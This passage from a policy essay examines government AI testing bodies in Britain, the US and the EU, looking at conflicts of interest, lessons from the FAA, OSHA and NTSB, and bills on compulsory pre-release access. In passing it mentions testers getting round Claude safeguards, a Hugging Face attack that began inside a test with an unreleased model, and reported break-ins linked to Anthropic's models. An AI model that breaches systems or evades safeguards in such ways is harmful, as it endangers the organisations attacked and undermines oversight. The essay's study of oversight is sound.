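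Critics might find Elizabeth Kelly's move the most suspicious, because she went to work for Anthropic, which her institute had tested. To show bias, they would need evidence that she had softened or delayed a finding about the company, and no such evidence is public. In late 2024, while she was director, her institute and AISI reported that they could get round the safeguards on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases. She also had an ordinary reason to leave government, since she had come from President Biden's White House and a new president had just taken office.

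Researchers will not soon be able to settle statistically whether the movement of staff weakens scrutiny. Suppose testers gave favourable verdicts on 65% of models from other developers and 73.5% of those from their future employers, a gap about as large as the smallest in the patent study. A researcher would need roughly 460 verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual threshold for statistical significance. AISI has evaluated a few dozen models. A bias of that size could therefore persist there for many years without being detected, so rules on conflicts of interest have to work without proof that anyone was biased.

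### Collin Burns's four days

Burns reportedly gave up his equity in Anthropic to lead CAISI, and was out after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, says that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. A Commerce Department official, however, told The Daily Signal that the department had decided to go in a different direction. The Daily Signal's article, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), says that Burns was still going through the formalities of joining when the department selected Chris Fall. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News says that the director was "hired and then fired within days".

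The two accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job, but not on the outcome. If the White House was worried about a conflict of interest, it had a milder option. CAISI could have kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic for a year or two, and he had reportedly already given up his financial stake. He had also worked for OpenAI, yet the Post's account mentions only Anthropic. Dislike of Anthropic would explain that better than a general concern about hiring developers' former staff.

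An administration can thus use the revolving door to justify choosing which companies' former employees may serve. That would not make CAISI independent of developers. If it accepted former OpenAI staff but turned away former Anthropic staff, it would lose expertise and still look partial. After this case, the next candidate also has a good reason to refuse the job, since a director who gives up shares may still be removed a few days later.

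### Divestment, recusal and waiting periods

American conflict-of-interest rules cover the most obvious cases, but they do not stop a CAISI director from going to work for a developer. Federal employees commit a crime if they take part in a specific official matter that affects their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. Ethics rules generally keep new officials out of specific matters involving a former employer for a year, unless their agency decides otherwise. After leaving, officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific case or contract that they personally handled, and senior officials face a one-year limit on lobbying their old agency.

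In Britain, the Business Appointment Rules require many departing civil servants to ask permission before taking certain outside jobs. The government can make senior officials wait up to two years before starting a job, or ban them from lobbying for up to two years. The rules rely mainly on employment contracts and the risk of embarrassment for enforcement, and MPs have often complained that they are weak. The Lake Charles case shows that even good rules need someone to apply them, because US federal law already prohibited what the inspector did.

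Divestment, or selling or giving up shares, is the simplest remedy for an official who would profit if a developer did well. It is hard to justify letting an official who owns shares in Anthropic decide whether to publish a finding about the company just before it sells shares to the public. But shares in a developer can be worth far more than a government salary. American officials can sometimes postpone the tax when the government requires them to sell, but this does not compensate them for shares or options they lose by leaving a company early. Divestment also does not address an official's friendships at the developer or hopes of a later job there.

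Officials who recuse themselves keep their posts but stay out of decisions about a particular company. After the Lake Charles scandal, the agency that replaced the Minerals Management Service barred new inspectors from inspecting a former employer's facilities for two years. AISI could do something similar because it has enough staff for someone else to take over. This would be harder for CAISI. If a director with Burns's background had to stay out of decisions about OpenAI and Anthropic, a deputy would have to handle the two oldest partners among the five developers with announced agreements.

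Recusal works better if it covers decisions but not advice. A former OpenAI engineer is probably the best person to explain where OpenAI's safeguards are likely to fail, so AISI should ask her. Someone else can decide whether the resulting attack is serious enough to report to ministers and how to describe it to the public.

Waiting periods address the hope of a future job, but they do the most harm to recruitment. A researcher who gave up £200,000 a year to spend two years at AISI would forgo £400,000. If she then had to wait a year in a job that paid no better, she would forgo £600,000. She would also spend that year away from the newest models, in a field where knowledge goes out of date quickly. Some of the best candidates would not apply. Tabakovic and Wollmann give the same warning about patent examiners, and Kempf thinks restricting analysts' moves without changing their pay might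 make ratings worse. deHaan and colleagues likewise expect that the SEC would have to pay more or struggle to attract the best lawyers.

Making everyone at AISI wait before joining a developer would therefore probably do more harm than good. Testers already have a professional reason to find flaws, and the case for a wait is much stronger for the few managers who negotiate access and approve reports. Keeping those managers on full pay for a six-month wait would remove most of the financial cost to them. AISI could require everyone else to disclose any job approach from a developer immediately and to stop working on that company's models until the talks end. It could also publish the number of staff who joined each developer every year, without names, at almost no cost.

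## Whether legal powers prevent capture, judged by other agencies

Stricter staff rules would not help AISI if a developer refused to hand over a model. A law could compel access, and many critics of the present system want one. If testers become partners because access is voluntary, agencies that can demand access should have avoided the problem. But the Minerals Management Service's Lake Charles inspectors took gifts from oil companies even though the agency could inspect any offshore platform it chose.

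Three other American agencies allow a closer comparison.

| Agency | What it can demand | What it still needs from industry |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft | Any design data; it can also refuse to certify an aircraft or ground it | Engineers who know the design, and prompt news of changes to it |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules | Entry to workplaces, with a warrant if the employer objects; it can also fine employers | Employers' own injury records, and some of their staff to help assess other sites |
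| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents | Evidence, by subpoena; it cannot regulate | Manufacturers' engineers to explain their equipment |

### The FAA and the 737 MAX

The FAA has the kind of power that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted for AISI. No new airliner can carry passengers in the United States until the FAA certifies its design. But the law lets the FAA delegate checks to the manufacturer's employees. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its staff belonged to a unit that did this work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing chose and paid them, and the FAA office that supervised them had only a few dozen people.

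The MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without pilot input. It relied on a single sensor. False readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and 346 people died.

In its September 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software MCAS came on unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew this, but the FAA did not find out. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in that role said they had perceived possible undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own experts after Boeing objected.

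Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but some FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. In October 2019, an international team of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed tests were adequate. The FAA had the legal right to see all of Boeing's data on MCAS, but it did not know what to ask for. The academics who studied Meta had the same problem.

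In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that its staff had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The month before, Congress had passed a reform law that required the FAA to approve each Boeing employee who acts on the agency's behalf, banned managers from interfering with those employees, and made manufacturers disclose more about critical systems. The law did not end delegation, because the FAA could not have replaced so many engineers quickly.

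The FAA took back the final inspection of each new MAX from Boeing in 2019, then began sharing it again in September 2025. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX because four bolts were missing. The FAA responded by limiting how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month. Neither AISI nor CAISI could impose a comparable limit on a developer.

The 737 MAX case is a poor guide to AI testing in some ways. AISI attacks models itself and does not let OpenAI's staff assess their own company's models. Aviation also has detailed safety standards and decades of accident records, so investigators could say fairly precisely what the FAA had missed. If AISI misses a dangerous ability, nobody may ever connect any resulting harm to the test. The comparison is closest on staffing, because a tester that had to examine every new model on CAISI's $10 million a year would soon be tempted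 to accept developers' own results.

### OSHA's trusted worksites

OSHA chose to use its powers less on some employers. Since 1982, its Voluntary Protection Programs have recognised worksites with good safety systems. OSHA removes participating sites from its list for routine inspections, though it can still investigate a death, a serious accident or a worker's complaint. Its teams check applicants on site, often with help from employees of other participating companies.

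The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programmes in 2009. The number of participating sites had more than doubled, from 1,039 in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. The GAO found that OSHA's controls were too weak to ensure that only qualified sites took part. After workers died at participating sites, OSHA's files did not show what its regional staff had done in response, so headquarters could not tell whether those sites still deserved their status. OSHA also had no proper goals or measures for judging whether the programmes made workplaces safer.

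OSHA could point to a growing list of participants as evidence of its work, much as CAISI can point to a growing number of agreements. The GAO recommended better records, stronger controls and proper performance measures, and OSHA tightened its procedures, but the problem persisted. In 2013, the Labor Department's inspector general estimated that about 13% of participants had injury rates above their industry's average or had broken safety rules.

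These findings show that an agency with full inspection powers can still lose track of whether its partners deserve their privileges. They do not prove that employers captured OSHA, or that the average participating site was dangerous. The closest parallel in AI is OpenAI's 2025 proposal that California treat a company as compliant once it signed an agreement with a federal agency.

The comparison with OSHA fails because companies gain different things from cooperating. Worksites that joined OSHA's programmes were exempt from otherwise compulsory inspections. OpenAI and Anthropic face no compulsory inspections by AISI or CAISI, so cooperating with either body adds scrutiny. That would change if legislators gave legal relief to companies that agreed to testing. OSHA can also count injuries at each site, while AISI has no similar measure of whether a developer has become careless.

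### The NTSB and the companies it investigates

The NTSB needs manufacturers at least as much as AISI needs developers. When an aircraft crashes, few people outside the company that built it can explain how a valve or line of code was meant to work. The NTSB therefore invites companies to join an investigation as "parties". Their engineers examine wreckage and data alongside the NTSB's staff, but lawyers and insurers may not represent them. The companies can also submit their own account of what happened, but they have no part in writing the NTSB's analysis. The board's members vote on the findings in public.

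A RAND study published in 2000 criticised the NTSB's reliance on help from companies involved in an accident. The companies best able to help are often the ones that victims' families will sue, so they have a strong reason to steer the investigation away from their own mistakes. RAND also found that the NTSB's staff were overworked and too isolated from outside experts. It recommended that the agency make more use of universities and government laboratories, so that investigators could check what manufacturers told them.

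The NTSB has shown that it will discipline a party. In April 2018, it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California because the company had published information about the crash before investigators checked it. Tesla said it had withdrawn by choice. The NTSB finished the investigation and reported in 2020 that Tesla's driver-assistance system had steered the car into a barrier while the driver was distracted.

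In June 2024, the NTSB punished Boeing for telling journalists about the investigation of the missing bolts. Boeing remained a party to the investigation but lost access to the information that investigators were gathering, and it could not question witnesses at the public hearing. The NTSB could still compel Boeing to give evidence. By contrast, if AISI fell out with Anthropic, Anthropic could cut off AISI's access.

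Even the NTSB's power to subpoena records doesn't help if a company never made them. When its investigators wanted Boeing's paperwork on the removal of a panel that later blew off one of its planes, Boeing said it could find no record of the work.

AI testing differs from NTSB investigations mainly in timing. The NTSB usually has a year or more after an accident and can choose when to announce its findings, while AISI may have only days before a launch. A manufacturer also has a stronger reason to join an NTSB investigation than to submit to a test before release, because the accident has already happened and the investigation will continue whether or not the manufacturer takes part.

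The NTSB would be a better model for incidents such as the Hugging Face attack in July. In November 2026, House Republicans proposed a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board, which would look for the causes of major cyber incidents but could not regulate companies or make them legally liable (ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*). The board would sit inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, so it might struggle to blame that agency for an attack. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department freely.

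### Access, knowledge and money

AISI and CAISI are now dependent in several ways at once, and these cases show those kinds of dependence separately. A law deals best with dependence on developers for access. If Parliament required Anthropic to give AISI every new model 20 days before launch, Anthropic could no longer punish a critical report by withholding its next model.

Legal powers would help less with getting information. A statute can require a company to supply test results or a list of known weaknesses, and can penalise false answers. The FAA had such powers, but they did not help it obtain facts it didn't know existed. A law could require developers to report certain things without being asked, such as any discovery that a safeguard had stopped working, but someone in the company would still have to decide whether an ambiguous result was serious enough to report.

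Legal powers do not supply expertise either. AISI would still recruit from a small field where developers pay far more, and would still need developers' engineers to explain unfamiliar systems. It could follow RAND's advice to the NTSB by having academics, national laboratories and former employees of other developers check what OpenAI's engineers say about OpenAI's model.

A tester that relies on an annual budget depends on the government even if it has a legal right to demand models. Parliament could address this separately by funding AISI through a compulsory levy on developers, much as financial firms pay for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The levy would not let OpenAI cut AISI's funding unless the company could negotiate the amount or what it got in return.

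The earlier invented example of cautious and frank reports shows how much compulsory access could be worth. A cautious tester with a 5% risk of losing access after each test produced a total value of about 69. If a law removed that risk, the total would be V = u ÷ (1 − 0.9), or ten times u, the value of each test.

Developers might respond to the law by volunteering less, which would make each test worth less than the original 10. A frank report would still add 4, so the law would do better than voluntary caution as long as the test itself was worth more than about 2.9. If ministers stopped the tester from publishing frank reports, the test would have to be worth more than about 6.9. A law that protected both access and publication could therefore leave the public better off even if developers became much less candid. If it protected only access, losing about a third of each test's value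 would be enough to make the public worse off.

### The European Union's first use of its powers

The European Union has come closest to compulsory access for a government tester. Its AI Act gives the European Commission, through its AI Office, power over companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

It can work through several steps:

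- Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand documents and other information from a developer.
- If the answers are inadequate, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It can also do this to investigate serious risks across the EU, and it can request access to the model's source code.
- Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

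A company that refuses access for an evaluation risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models in use. A second went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Press reports sometimes merged the two, which made the safety inquiry look larger than it probably was.

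Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relies on Euronews, reports that the office asked about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's break-ins at three organisations after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. This gave the office a clear advantage over AISI and CAISI, because it had a legal power to ask for more when a company's voluntary account left gaps.

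The Commission began gently, as responsive regulation would recommend. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) describes such requests as a step before any formal investigation. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, was blunter on 11 September, saying that AI companies should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

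By early December, there was no public sign that the office had used its power to evaluate a model or ordered a company to withdraw one. It may not have been ready. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was still building secure facilities for testing the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The EU thus had legal powers before it had all the technical means to use them, while Britain had built the technical means first. The Commission's contact with the companies also shows that a regulator with compulsory powers still needs to work with developers.

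The Act is also weakest before a model's release, the period AISI cares about most. It does not require government testing before release, and its duties fall mainly on companies that put models on the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. Developers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

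The Act does not require the AI Office to publish its evaluations. Officials must protect trade secrets, and they may decline to comment during an investigation to avoid prejudicing it. The office depends on the EU and the Commission for its money and staff. A company can no longer veto a test, but a commissioner who wanted to avoid a dispute with Washington could still decide not to pursue a request.

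### Proposals in Britain

In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a dedicated British regulator with the power to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene over identified harms. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the institute praised AISI's technical ability but criticised its reliance on voluntary cooperation and its lack of connection to anyone who could act on its findings.

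A law that only compelled access would let AISI learn more, but AISI would still have to persuade the developer to fix each flaw. A regulator that set conditions for release could require the fix. If AISI kept doing the testing, its scientists could keep working closely with developers' engineers while other officials decided what to require, much as Araujo and colleagues recommended. The regulator would need AISI's frank opinion in writing, which would make it harder for AISI to soften its conclusions unnoticed.

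None of the three powers alone would protect the publication of test results or secure AISI's budget. A statute could do both, for example by requiring a published annual summary of every completed test and requiring that funding be set for several years at a time.

Ritchie proposes a narrower law that would enforce the Seoul commitments and add compulsory testing before release. Companies would probably accept this more easily than an entirely new set of rules. But enforcing those commitments alone would not guarantee AISI any time with a new model, so Parliament would have to write its own terms for access.

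The UK government has been reluctant to introduce binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, although Labour promised them before the 2024 election. In November 2025, a technology minister, Baroness Lloyd, told Parliament that "AI is already regulated in the UK" according to how people use it (Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*). The King's Speech in May 2026 listed 37 bills but announced no plans for further AI regulation (Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*). One of the bills would temporarily relax existing rules so that companies could try out new products.

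Regulating use works reasonably well for a hospital's diagnostic software, because a medical regulator can assess it. Regulating use does not help AISI get a general model before anyone uses it. Narayan had hinted at regulation, but even Anthropic's refusal to hand over Mythos 5.1 did not lead to a bill.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* notes that safety standards and the science of AI risk are still immature, and describes a debate over whether a new regulator should come soon or later. One option is to give ministers interim powers. The immaturity of the science is a reasonable argument for delaying a law that defines a "safe" model, but a weaker one for delaying a right to test models, because Parliament can require developers to let AISI run tests without knowing which test is best.

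### H.R. 9363 and its rivals

The American bill that would write CAISI into law is less ambitious than its supporters sometimes suggest. Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363 on 18 June 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The House Science Committee approved it unanimously later that month (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would rename CAISI again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

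The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text that went before the committee, would leave access voluntary. CAISI's director would set up a process for companies to "enter into a voluntary agreement" but would gain no power to make or enforce rules. The committee's summary, *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, presents stronger voluntary collaboration as one of the bill's benefits.

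The director could publish an evaluation if he or she thought it appropriate, but would not have to. CAISI would also need a developer's consent to publish information the developer had supplied, as it would under the June draft of the Great American AI Act. If this bill had been law in June 2026, the White House could still have told CAISI to stop publishing, and the director could have complied without violating the bill.

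The bill would give CAISI some protection from neglect. The president could not abolish it by executive order while the law was in force. The director would join White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The commerce secretary would have to report to Congress each year on CAISI's goals and priorities and how the department measured its success. If the reports were candid, they would help outsiders notice changes in CAISI's mission.

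The bill would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032, twice its present budget. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and could give CAISI less. The law would also expire after five years, so if Congress passed it this winter, CAISI would lose its statutory basis a few months into the last year of authorised funding.

Obernolte himself thinks $20 million is too little. He told Kratsios at the July hearing that the amount needed would probably be "closer to $100 million a year", FedScoop reports. His June draft would have authorised $100 million for each year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. He offered an amendment to raise the figure in H.R. 9363 but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior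 Democrat, said she would have supported it.

The House Science Committee accepted amendments that gave CAISI extra work, including standards for AI agents and studies of how far AI can do AI research by itself. More duties without more money would make CAISI more likely to drift into being the developers' partner.

The bill does more to address expertise. CAISI could hire up to 15 specialists outside the normal federal rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary. Kratsios told the hearing that he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty". They would bring knowledge CAISI lacks, but many of its best testers would then expect to return to industry within a few years.

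*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the full House had not voted on H.R. 9363 by mid-September, when Obernolte said his AI bills might be combined into one package for a vote in December. There was no sign of a vote by early December. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that a Senate bill from February 2026 would also make CAISI permanent, and that it too relies on voluntary standards.

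A very different bill, the American AI Security Act, would compel access. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA their most capable models before release, and information about training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to check whether a model could help with serious cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take another 30 if necessary. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model.

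| Law or proposal | Compels access? | Protects publication? | Secures funding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, mainly for models on the EU market | No duty to publish evaluations | No, the AI Office relies on EU budgets |
| Ada Lovelace Institute's British regulator | Yes, with conditions on release | Not through the powers proposed | Not through the powers proposed |
| British government's position, 2026 | No | No | AISI's money depends on ministers |
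| H.R. 9363 | No | No, publication is optional | Authorises $20 million a year but does not provide it |
| American AI Security Act | Yes, for the NSA | No public reporting duty described by MeriTalk | No funding described by MeriTalk |

### Objections to compulsory access

Developers object that compulsory testing would slow them down. Gottheimer and Lawler tried to address this by letting a company release its model if the government missed its deadline. But with too few testers, companies could release models before the reviews were finished. If five developers each submitted four models a year, twenty 30-day reviews would take 600 days, so the NSA would need at least two full teams, or four if every review used the extension. Substantial changes to existing models would need reviews too. An administration that disliked the law could defeat it by leaving the testing jobs unfilled.

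A better design might guarantee a short testing period for every model and a longer one only when early tests found something alarming. AISI's tiers of testing already work roughly this way.

When technology changes quickly, a badly worded legal power can also end up covering the wrong things. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous system to shut down and would fine companies that disobeyed up to $20 million a day. But it covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured tests, whereas the Hugging Face attack began inside a test, with an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore raises the question of whether the bill would cover the breach that prompted it.

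A law that forced developers to send copies of their models to several governments would add to the risks of theft and tampering that Hurel and colleagues describe. Testers could avoid most of that risk by working inside a developer's secure facility. But the developer would then control the building and the computers, so AISI would want a legal guarantee that nobody was recording its questions.

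Secrecy can also defeat the purpose of the law. The NSA is good at protecting models from theft, but it publishes little. Under the Gottheimer bill, the public might learn less from a compulsory NSA test than it has from AISI's voluntary ones.

The hardest objection to legal powers in Britain is that nearly all the models AISI most wants to test come from abroad. If Parliament required 30 days of testing before a company released a model in Britain, OpenAI could launch in the United States first and in Britain a month later. Criminals everywhere else would have the model while AISI was still testing it. A developer might also skip a market as small as Britain. In 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, Meta withheld an advanced version of its Llama model from the EU, a far larger market.

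A British law would also force American companies to choose between governments if the White House again asked them to hold models back. They would probably obey the US government, because their headquarters and most of their staff are in the US. The law could still help, because OpenAI would have to delay its British launch or break the law openly, and ministers would know before the public had the model that access had failed. But for the newest American models, Britain probably needs an agreement with the US government as well as a law.

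The events of 2026 make the objection about political control especially serious in the United States. A president who could order tests and delay launches would have a new way to reward friendly companies and punish others, as the dispute over Anthropic's models that summer suggests. If the NSA could hold a model for 60 days, an official might hold Anthropic's for the full 60 and one from a company on better terms with the White House for only ten, and classify the reasons.

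Congress could reduce that risk by giving the powers to a body more like the NTSB, whose five members serve fixed terms and may not include more than three from one party. H.R. 9363 would let the commerce secretary appoint CAISI's director, with no fixed term and no Senate vote. The NTSB's structure does not fully protect it from presidential intervention. In May 2025, President Trump removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. But Brown's removal was reported within days, while the public learned that CAISI had been told to stop publishing only through anonymous sources.
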